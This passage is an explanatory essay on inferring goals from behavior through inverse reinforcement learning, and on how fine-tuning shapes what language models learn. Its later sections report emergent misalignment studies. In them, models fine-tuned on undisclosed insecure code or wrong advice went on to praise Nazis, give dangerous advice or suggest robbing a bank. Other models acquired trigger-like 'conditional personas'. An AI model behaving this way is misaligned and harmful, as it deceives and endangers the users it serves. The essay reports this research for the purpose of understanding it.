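Many sets of probabilities would produce the same averages. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and adds no other preference. A reward of zero would make every route equally likely, so a record in which drivers clearly favor some routes is now evidence against that reward.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips that the algorithm hadn't trained on, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The improvement is modest, but the learned weights worked for trips to many different destinations.

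If the drivers' true reward depends only on the listed features, a policy that matches the drivers' feature averages scores as well on that reward as they did, even if the algorithm has the weights wrong. This guarantee applies to the roads where the averages match. On different roads, wrong weights could lead to bad routes.

This could happen with the grant officer's record. Suppose the officer picked clinics 98% of the time, and a clinic always scored one point higher than the alternative on both lives saved and the board's approval. The two weights must then add up to about 3.9, the natural logarithm of 98/2, but the record doesn't determine how much of that belongs to each. An algorithm that starts both weights at zero will raise them equally and finish with 1.95 each. Now suppose nets score one point higher than clinics on lives saved and one point lower on approval.

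| Weight on lives saved | Weight on approval | Clinics chosen in the record | Nets chosen in the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1.95 | 1.95 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 3.9 | 98% | 2% |

So the algorithm would predict a coin toss, although an officer with either goal alone would almost always make the same choice. (If the officer had picked clinics every time, the best-fitting weights would grow without limit, so the algorithm would also need a cap on them.)

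### What people want and how well they choose

A choice also depends on how good the person is at getting what they want. A common formula for this, known as Boltzmann rationality, adds a number β for how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, A and B, it is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

Suppose someone picks A over B 88% of the time. Then β(R_A − R_B) is ln(88/12), or about 2. We can infer this product from their choices, but not β or R_A − R_B separately.

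| β | R_A − R_B | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Strongly prefers A and chooses rather carelessly |
| 2 | 1 | Prefers A less strongly and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −2 | Wants B and usually picks A by mistake |

The first two people both want A, so an assistant that confused them would still bring each of them the right thing. Telling them apart matters only if the strength of the preference matters, for instance when weighing it against another person's. But an assistant that confused either of them with the last person would bring the wrong thing. Someone who had mixed up the labels on two buttons might behave like the last person, and watching them press the buttons another thousand times would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

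The standard formula allows only positive values of β. This assumption is sensible, but the researcher has to supply it because the observed choices would look the same without it.

### The argument from Occam's razor

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general than a minus sign. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

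1. Behavior depends on what a person wants and on how the person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants by a reward function and the process of choosing by a planner, which includes all of the person's skills, mistakes and biases.
2. Suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching the person for longer would then add nothing.
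3. For any reward function, there is a planner that leads from it to exactly this behavior. It could simply ignore the reward and output the behavior. So behavior alone rules out no reward function.
4. When several explanations fit the evidence, people usually prefer the simplest. Here, the simplest explanation is the planner and reward function that the shortest computer program can produce.
5. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behavior can be.
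6. A realistic explanation is more complicated, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail.

It follows that a preference for simplicity would favor an absurd explanation over the true one.

The table shows the absurd explanations and what each would mean for the grant officer. A program that explains the officer's behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and each absurd explanation needs only a line or two of code beyond that.

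| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed behavior, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The officer funds clinics but wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | The officer wants to make exactly the choices they made |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | The officer hates those choices and always picks the worst option |

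The claim that a realistic explanation must be more complicated is the least certain part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation of someone's shopping would have to specify the size of such effects. They also note that people disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are irrational.

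But another of their results doesn't depend on this claim. If we reverse the sign of the true reward function, and change the true planner so that it reverses the sign back before making a decision, the behavior stays the same and the program's length changes only slightly. Simplicity therefore gives at most a weak reason to think that the officer wanted to save children rather than let them die. The evidence that settles the question has to come from somewhere else.

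The practical consequences could be serious. Regret is the value an assistant loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Without assumptions about how the person chooses, the person's behavior can't rule out that reward function.

People still manage to judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. One example is that people are more likely to get what they want than the opposite. An algorithm needs some normative assumptions too, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones will be sufficient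 with enough data.

### Watching someone in several environments

Observing the person under different conditions can help resolve the ambiguity about their reward function if the observer already knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

Suppose two grant officers can each fund either a clinic, which has a 50% chance of opening, or a school program that is certain to be worth 3 to them. The first officer cares about results and values a clinic at 10 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. The second just likes funding clinics and values every clinic grant at 5, whether or not the clinic opens. Both choose the clinic, which is worth 5 on average to each of them. If only 10% of clinics opened, a clinic grant would be worth 1 to the first officer, who would switch to the school program, but still 5 to the second, who wouldn't. Their choices reveal the difference in their goals only when the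 success rate changes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an algorithm with a standard model of choice can't distinguish between reward functions that fit the same behavior in a single environment. This is harmless while the environment stays the same, because under Boltzmann rationality all the reward functions that fit also rank policies in the same order. But if actions come to have different effects, or the planner discounts future rewards at a different rate, the inferred reward function may be as wrong as possible by their measure.

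This is true even if the change is tiny. A reward function could add 1,000 points when a clinic opens and subtract 1,000 when it doesn't. If half of clinics open, these rewards average to zero and don't affect any choice. If 51% open, they add an average of 20 points to the value of a grant, far more than anything else in the example. Limiting the size of rewards would rule out such extreme cases, but that is another assumption.

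Observing behavior in several environments gives more encouraging results. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), note that even perfect knowledge of optimal behavior in one environment doesn't determine the reward function. But they show that if an agent's choices are partly random in a known way, much as in maximum-entropy inference, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that observing someone in suitably different environments can guarantee that the inferred reward transfers, even when the observations don't fully determine the reward.

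*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies another approach, in which an agent acts for a person in a series of tasks and the person demonstrates the right behavior only when the agent does worse than they would have. The aim is to need few such demonstrations.

None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, which holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Varying the environment helps to distinguish an officer who wants to save lives from one who wants to please the board, but it can't rule out an officer who wants the opposite and always chooses the action that serves that goal least.

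### Learning how people make mistakes

Another response is to study people's mistakes. If researchers have examples of people whose goals they already know, an algorithm can learn how people act on their goals, including the mistakes they make.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) trained a network to predict a task's rewards directly from behavior. In one experiment, the task was for a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and move it to a target, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached toward the target. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Policies that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

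In a simpler reaching task, the demonstrator reached for the wrong place, which in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The network could still infer the goal as long as each wrong place corresponded to only one goal. This is much like identifying the person who wants B but keeps choosing A. The network learned to do this from 1,280 tasks in which the researchers had supplied the rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as the training data grow without limit, their approach gets as close to the true rewards as the behavior allows.

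*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) shows that even behavioral cloning can help to identify goals. In its example, a person's shop and workplace are in different directions. The direct routes to the shop are equally long, but the person nearly always takes the one through a park to the north. If the person sets off east, an observer who knows this habit should guess that they are going to work. GRAIL trains a separate policy for each possible goal and then checks which policy best matches a new, incomplete route. In a test with six possible goals and deliberately wasteful movements, the version that used cloning scored 0.84 out of 1 after seeing 30% of each route, while a method that had learned efficient routes to each goal scored 0.57.

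Both methods can remove the ambiguity between planner and reward, but only for people who make the same kinds of mistakes as the people in the training data. They also require someone to say what those people wanted. The researchers could do this because they had designed the tasks. For grant officers, someone would have to ask them or judge what they wanted, and this would introduce the normative assumptions.

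### Looking beyond behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to suggest a further source of evidence. Alice has a hand that only one other hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that one. She calls. She may want money, and call because she has calculated the odds and thinks she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

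We might be able to tell what Alice wants if we could look at the procedure she used. If she estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when her chances were good, that suggests she wants money, whereas if she estimated them from Bob's behavior and called when they were bad, that suggests she wants Bob.

This kind of evidence can distinguish between combinations of planner and reward that produce identical behavior, which observing behavior in more environments cannot do. But we would have to interpret the procedure correctly. A variable called "chance of winning" might not represent the chance of winning, and neurons don't have labels. The grant officer's notes would be easier to read, but an observer would still have to assume the officer wrote them honestly.

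### When the model of choice is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a simple model of how people make decisions and hope it is close enough. Even the standard models can disagree. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two begin with the same turn. Maximum-entropy inference gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities separately at each intersection gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others.

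Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. If the aim is only to find the best policy for the same environment, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality works as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. For example, if an officer picks the best program 40% of the time and two others 30% each, the algorithm still identifies the best one. But if the officer picks the second-best program 60% of the time out of habit, the algorithm wrongly identifies that program as the best.

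Recovering a correct ranking of all policies is harder, because the person's mistakes have to follow the formula exactly, except that β can be wrong. Slightly wrong assumptions about what actions lead to, or about how heavily the person discounts the future, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Discounting is a realistic worry because most methods assume a constant discount rate, while behavioral research suggests that people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

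These results describe the worst case, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 2021 in which a wrong model of choice caused large errors and a more accurate model reduced them, so a better understanding of human psychology should help. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that the usual methods assume people choose optimally, apart from random noise, although many studies document how people depart from this pattern.

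Sometimes a person's choices look wrong only because the record leaves out information they used. If a doctor gives a drug because a patient looks pale, but the file doesn't mention this, the treatment looks like a mistake or evidence of an odd preference. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation.

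People also learn on the job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error assumed the person's policy stays the same. An officer's first 50 grants might reflect inexperience, and an algorithm that treats them like the last 50 could mistake errors for preferences.

### When an inferred reward transfers

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an inferred reward still works when actions have different consequences. They created sets of ten small simulated environments, each with 20 situations and five actions. Within a set, the rewards were the same but the actions had different effects. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. Learners that inferred a reward used it to make a new plan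 for each environment, while the policy cloned from the expert's actions stayed the same.

The table shows the loss in the worst of the new environments, multiplied by 100, so lower numbers are better.

| What the learner used | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, others very different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred from environments the algorithm selected | 2.86 | 12.63 |
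| Reward inferred from all ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The reward transferred well when it was inferred from several environments that were all about equally different, but a reward inferred from only one transferred badly and did worse than copying the expert. This was probably because planning in a new environment relied on parts of the reward that the demonstrations hadn't determined. An algorithm that infers goals can therefore be less reliable than one that copies behavior if its data come from a single setting, as the grant officer's do.

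Villin and colleagues also prove that, after an initial period, the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment may add error that no amount of data from the old ones can remove, because it concerns parts of the reward that none of them reveals. The simulated expert made choices exactly as the algorithm assumed, but a real person wouldn't, and this would add to the error.

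In another test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, and it often picked ones in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the expert could only wander at random, which showed that all the other squares were worth the same. With the best version of this method, 20 demonstrations were as useful as 100 from mazes taken in turn.

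## Whether cloning and goal inference differ for text

In Villin's tests, an inferred reward was useful because the learner could make a new plan when its actions had different effects. A language model's actions are tokens, and the immediate effect of each token is always to add itself to the end of the text. This makes it easier to infer a reward from text than from driving, but it also removes some of the usual advantages of reward inference over cloning.

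### When the effect of every action is known

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the text "The color of the sky" and outputs "is". The next situation is certain to be "The color of the sky is". This certainty removes wrong assumptions about the effects of actions as one source of error in inferring rewards.

Text also differs from a city in that its routes never rejoin. A driver who takes a wrong turn can get back to the planned road, but a model that only adds tokens can't delete a wrong one. A child who watches someone open a jar can get the same result with different movements, but when the result is the text itself, a learner has to choose the same tokens as the demonstrator.

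Knowing that each new token is added to the end of the text makes it easier to infer which texts the grant officer favors, but not which outcomes, because that rule can't be used to predict what happens when a foundation funds a clinic.

### Fine-tuning as matching a distribution of texts

Sun shows that supervised fine-tuning matches a demonstrator's whole texts, and not only their individual tokens. Let E(y | x) be the probability that the officer writes text y in response to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability that the model does. A standard measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

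divergence = Σ E(y | x) × log[E(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The sum covers every possible text. The derivation has four steps:

1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the formula splits into the average of log E minus the average of log π, both taken over texts the officer writes.
2. Training can't change the officer, so the first average is fixed. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the average of log π(y | x).
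3. As with cloning, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens.
4. Nobody has every text the officer might write, so the average over the recorded texts stands in for the full one. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

This version, called the forward divergence, averages over the officer's texts, so it heavily penalizes a model for missing things the officer writes. The reverse divergence swaps E and π, so it averages over the model's texts and penalizes the model for writing things the officer wouldn't.

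Suppose the officer usually sends either a brief or a detailed rejection letter, but very occasionally sends a muddled one. Neither model in the table can match this mix exactly.

| | Officer | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief letter | 49.5% | 30% | 98% |
| Detailed letter | 49.5% | 30% | 1% |
| Muddled letter | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Forward divergence | | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| Reverse divergence | | 1.18 | 0.63 |

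The forward divergence favors the broad model, which covers both styles but often writes nonsense, while the reverse divergence favors the narrow one, which writes well in a single style. Sun therefore suggests ordinary fine-tuning for tasks with a definite answer and the alternatives for open-ended ones, though Sun's notes are preliminary and include no experiments. If a model could match the officer exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

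The reverse divergence is harder to use because nobody knows how likely the officer was to write the model's texts. Sun addresses this by training a discriminator to tell the officer's texts from the model's and using its score as a kind of reward. But that score only measures resemblance to the officer's texts. Once the model's texts match the officer's, the best a discriminator can do is give every text a 50% chance of being the officer's, so the score gives the model nothing further to optimize.

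So changing the divergence changes which imperfect copy wins, but it doesn't help to distinguish between goals that would produce the same texts.

### Next-token training with an added term

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two approaches more directly. They start from inverse soft-Q-learning, a method that gives each action a value, Q, which counts both its immediate reward and the later rewards it makes possible. The value of the current situation is V = log Σ exp(Q), summing over all possible actions. The policy takes each action with probability exp(Q − V).

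Language models already use this formula to turn the raw scores they compute for tokens into probabilities. We can therefore treat those scores as Q and work out an implied reward for each token:

reward = V(text so far) + log π(token) − γ × V(text with the token added)

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. By measuring the mismatch between model and expert with a different divergence, Wulfmeier and colleagues arrive at this loss for each token in the demonstrations:

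loss = −log π(token) + λ × reward²

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second is a temporal-difference term, which compares values before and after a step. Suppose γ is 1, λ is 0.1, V is 2 before a token and log π is −0.5. If V is 1.6 afterward, the implied reward is −0.1 and the loss is about 0.50. If V is 4 afterward, the reward is −2.5 and the loss rises to about 1.13, even though the token's probability is the same.

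Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves the token rewards undetermined. If we add 10 to the raw score of every possible next token, the probabilities and the ordinary loss stay the same, but V rises by 10, which changes the implied rewards. The added term removes much of this ambiguity by favoring small rewards, but it uses no new information about the person.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on summaries of news articles and online posts, school math problems, and English-to-German translation. Models trained with the added term did slightly better, but the larger benefit was usually more varied output. On the smallest set of news summaries, the model trained the ordinary way overfitted and got worse over time, while the model trained with the added term didn't. Letting the model also learn from some of its own text increased variety further but hardly improved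 accuracy on math, perhaps because the model still couldn't undo a mistake.

They also checked whether the rewards from this last version tracked the quality of the model's answers. With a rank correlation of 1, ranking the answers by reward and by quality would give the same order.

| Task | Measure of quality | Added term | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | Overlap with a reference summary | 0.41 to 0.65 | About −0.05 |
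| Translation | Overlap with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Math | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The learned rewards clearly contain some information about quality. But the two stronger correlations are with overlap with a reference text, so a reward for writing like the demonstrator could also correlate well. The correlation was weakest in math, where success doesn't depend on resemblance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because only the final number counts, which makes the reward harder to learn. They had no true reward to compare the learned rewards with in any of the tasks.

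### Reconstructing a reward that researchers already know

Researchers can check an inferred reward if they trained the model on a known one. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used reinforcement learning to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward by fitting a scoring rule that ranked the models' outputs from after this training above those from before it.

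The reconstructed rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. They also worked as training signals. On one benchmark, training with the original reward reduced the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the reconstructed reward reduced it to about 6.2%.

When the original training had gone badly, though, accuracy for the smaller model was only 50%, no better than chance. Even with good training, eight reconstructed rewards performed about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations, but an auditor can't tell from the outputs which reward the developers used.

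The task was also fairly easy because the researchers knew which property to look for and had the same model from before and after training. The foundation has no version of the grant officer from before they had their goal. It could compare the officer's texts with an ordinary model's, but these would differ in vocabulary and tone as well as in anything related to goals.

In a simpler experiment with one-sentence descriptions, adding toxic examples improved the reconstruction, while adding more harmless ones made it worse. As with the officer's record, contrasting examples helped more than additional similar ones.

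*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by estimating a range of plausible rewards instead of one. Each round of examples narrows the range, and the method flags unfamiliar prompts on which the plausible rewards disagree. This is an improvement because an auditor can see where not to trust the result. But to keep the calculation manageable, the method treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the uncertainty about the others. The officer's record determines only the sum of the weights on lives saved and board approval, but more data would still shrink the estimated range for each weight. The audit could therefore show increasing certainty about the individual weights, even though the data can't determine them.

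### Is fine-tuning already inverse reinforcement learning?

Two groups reached a stronger conclusion. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft-Q-learning, and concludes that it learns a reward as well as a policy. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which we can calculate from its raw scores (logits).

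If this reward represented the person's goal, it would largely answer the question of whether fine-tuning teaches goals. But consider what happens when we add up the token rewards for a whole response, with γ at 1. Each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first:

total reward = log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't affect which one scores higher. The response that the model was already more likely to give therefore always gets the higher reward.

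Suppose a fine-tuned model recommends clinics 98% of the time and something else 2%. The implied reward favors clinics by log(98/2), or about 3.9. If nets then become cheaper and the model recommends clinics 90% of the time and nets 10%, the implied reward still favors clinics, by log(90/10), or about 2.2. We can't use this reward to show that recommending clinics is wrong, because we calculated it from the model's recommendations.

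The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a model that has learned only a habit, whose implied reward is for following that habit. This is close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which the officer made each choice simply because they wanted to make that choice. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that their method can't recover the true reward, and show that repeating it on the improved model adds nothing.

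Training on the implied reward can still change a model by pushing it toward its most probable responses. A model that recommends clinics 60% of the time would move toward recommending them every time. That might remove careless mistakes, but it would also strengthen a bad habit. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that the method could amplify a model's biases.

Their experiments show that the reward is nevertheless useful. On a benchmark of paired answers, it picked the better one 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best of four trained reward models (70.1%). Using it to train a math model raised the average score on five tests from 33.0 to 38.8. So a model's probabilities contain information about quality that its ordinary answers don't fully reflect. But the experiments used general-purpose or math models and judged them on correct or widely preferred answers, so they don't show that fine-tuning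 on one person's record extracts that person's goal.

Li, Vu and colleagues found a better signal by rewarding each token with its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under a version saved halfway through fine-tuning. Models trained further on this reward beat the original fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and test. Models trained on the finished model's log-probability alone won only 40% to 51%, partly because that reward is higher for short answers.

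The comparison measures what the second half of training changed, so it is more informative than the finished model's probabilities alone. For the officer's record, it would help separate what the model learned late in fine-tuning from what it already knew. But if the model learned "fund clinics" in that later stage, the reward would favor clinics.

### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar situations

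In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. One model in each pair calculated its reward from the probability of the response. The other used a separate output layer to calculate it from the network's internal representation of the response. Both ranked all the original responses correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the model with the separate output layer still ranked all of them correctly, but the probability-based model got only about 2% right.

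That is far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues explain that raising the probability of some words can lower the probability of others that mean the same thing. A reward that represented the goal of agreeing would depend less on the wording.

The same study also contains evidence on the other side. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on general chat and tested them on math and code, the probability-based rewards did as well or better. In another test, the models had to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The probability-based reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, although the same model couldn't produce a single correct route. So a reward calculated from a policy can reveal knowledge that the policy's answers don't show, and it can sometimes transfer to new subjects. However, these models learned from pairs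 of better and worse answers, and a record of one person's choices may lack that contrast.

Recent work also tries to keep the reward separate from the policy. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a trained model's objective as a separate network, so that researchers can check it for signs that the model exploited flaws in its training reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write reward functions as code and keep improving the ones that best explain an expert's behavior. They tested this on simulated robots, simple instruction-following worlds and phone apps, where actions do more than add a word to a text.

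A reward of this kind for the grant officer could score each program's expected results instead of the recommendation's wording. The code might count either lives saved per dollar or clinics, and anyone reading it could see which. The reward could also rank nets above clinics after the price change, even if the fine-tuned model didn't. But the original 200 decisions would fit either way of counting.

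## How narrow fine-tuning changes a model's apparent character

The grant officer's 200 decisions fit several goals, so what a fine-tuned model learns from them depends partly on its pretraining. Pretraining text about thousands of officials, doctors and economists shows which opinions, habits and aims tend to go together in one person, so a few examples of someone's work may be enough for a model to adopt related traits that the examples don't show. Researchers have tested this mostly with narrow, artificial data, and fine-tuning often changed the models' answers on subjects absent from the data.

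### What sort of character would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the premise that a language model can't continue a story well without representing what the characters want. A persona is a character of this kind, with traits and apparent aims, that the model enacts in its output.

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, the character that answers users. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Marks and colleagues name this idea and collect the evidence for it, but don't present it as new.

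Fine-tuning a model to give response y to prompt x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 19th century.

A strict version of this view treats each training example as evidence in Bayes' theorem. Suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters: competent and honest, careless, or malicious. The training examples contain insecure code that it gives users without telling them. The starting probabilities and the rates in the second column are invented.

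| Character | Writes insecure code unasked | At the start | After one example | After three | After three, if users asked for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 2% | 90% | 34% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Careless | 30% | 9% | 51% | 32% | 9% |
| Malicious | 80% | 1% | 15% | 68% | 1% |

The malicious character starts as the least likely of the three but ends up the most likely, because it most reliably writes insecure code that users didn't ask for. If users had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the examples would be no evidence of which one was answering.

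Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, because later training creates some internal features that pretraining didn't. They are also unsure how much of a system's behavior the Assistant persona explains, and whether anything else could have aims.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The standard test for it uses eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and a second model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is coherent.

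Two control datasets help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Models trained on this data also passed the standard test. Since the answers were the same as in the original data, they can't explain the misalignment alone, and it depended on what they implied about whoever gave them.

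A later experiment used models that had only been pretrained and varied the name of the speaker who supplied the code. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers.

| Training data | Speaker called "User_2" | Speaker called "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

The name may have mattered so much because an assistant that posts bad code is betraying the person it works for, while an anonymous user who does so is unremarkable.

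However, asking for the insecure code didn't completely remove the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version of the data. When they put the standard questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, although the prompt said the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

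In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers suggest that models can learn "conditional personas". Such a persona is partly like a habit, since a familiar situation triggers it, but the resulting behavior is much broader than adding poison to fish recipes.

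### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for signs of such characters in a model's internal activity. They began by showing that the effect isn't specific to code. They used GPT-4o to write questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, one model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

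To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. The search had four steps:

1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data.
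3. They artificially raised each of these features in the original model, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They examined the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Raising this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were related to sarcasm. One of them was more active in models trained on obviously wrong answers, and those models also gave more absurd answers. This fits the persona account well, since someone who gives obviously wrong advice may be joking.

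These experiments are better evidence than the changes in behavior alone, because the researchers intervened on the features. But the method can only find features that the autoencoder learned from pretraining text, so it would miss any new mechanism that fine-tuning created.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. In the largest, raising a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In the three smaller models, they also tried features picked at random from those that had changed most, and these almost never had this effect.

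Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on more of this text might bring the character out if such text had created the features, but it mostly didn't. After fine-tuning on the human-written documents, the largest model gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case 32% of its answers were incoherent. They also had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent, compared with 4.0% misaligned answers for similar pairs based on random documents.

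One reason may be that a web page about a villain, pasted in as an answer, reveals little about the character who is answering. The experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing mattered. Wang and colleagues also had weak results with human-written data, which led to broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues know of no human-written fine-tuning data that clearly causes emergent misalignment. A real person's record might therefore shift a model's character less than these experiments suggest, or might shift it only if the record has the form of answers to requests.

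### Two hundred answers about economics

Harmless data can also have broad effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The right-leaning answers favored free markets and low government spending. All the answers were in dry academic prose and stuck to economics. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked each copy about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment, food and vacations. A judge model scored how far each response leaned left or right.

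Training on the slanted answers moved the model in the expected direction on most subjects. Its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. When asked what it thought of various groups of people, the right-leaning version gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. The table shows the average shift on unrelated subjects, with negative numbers for shifts to the right.

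| Model and training data | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 200 economics answers | −0.19 | +0.17 |
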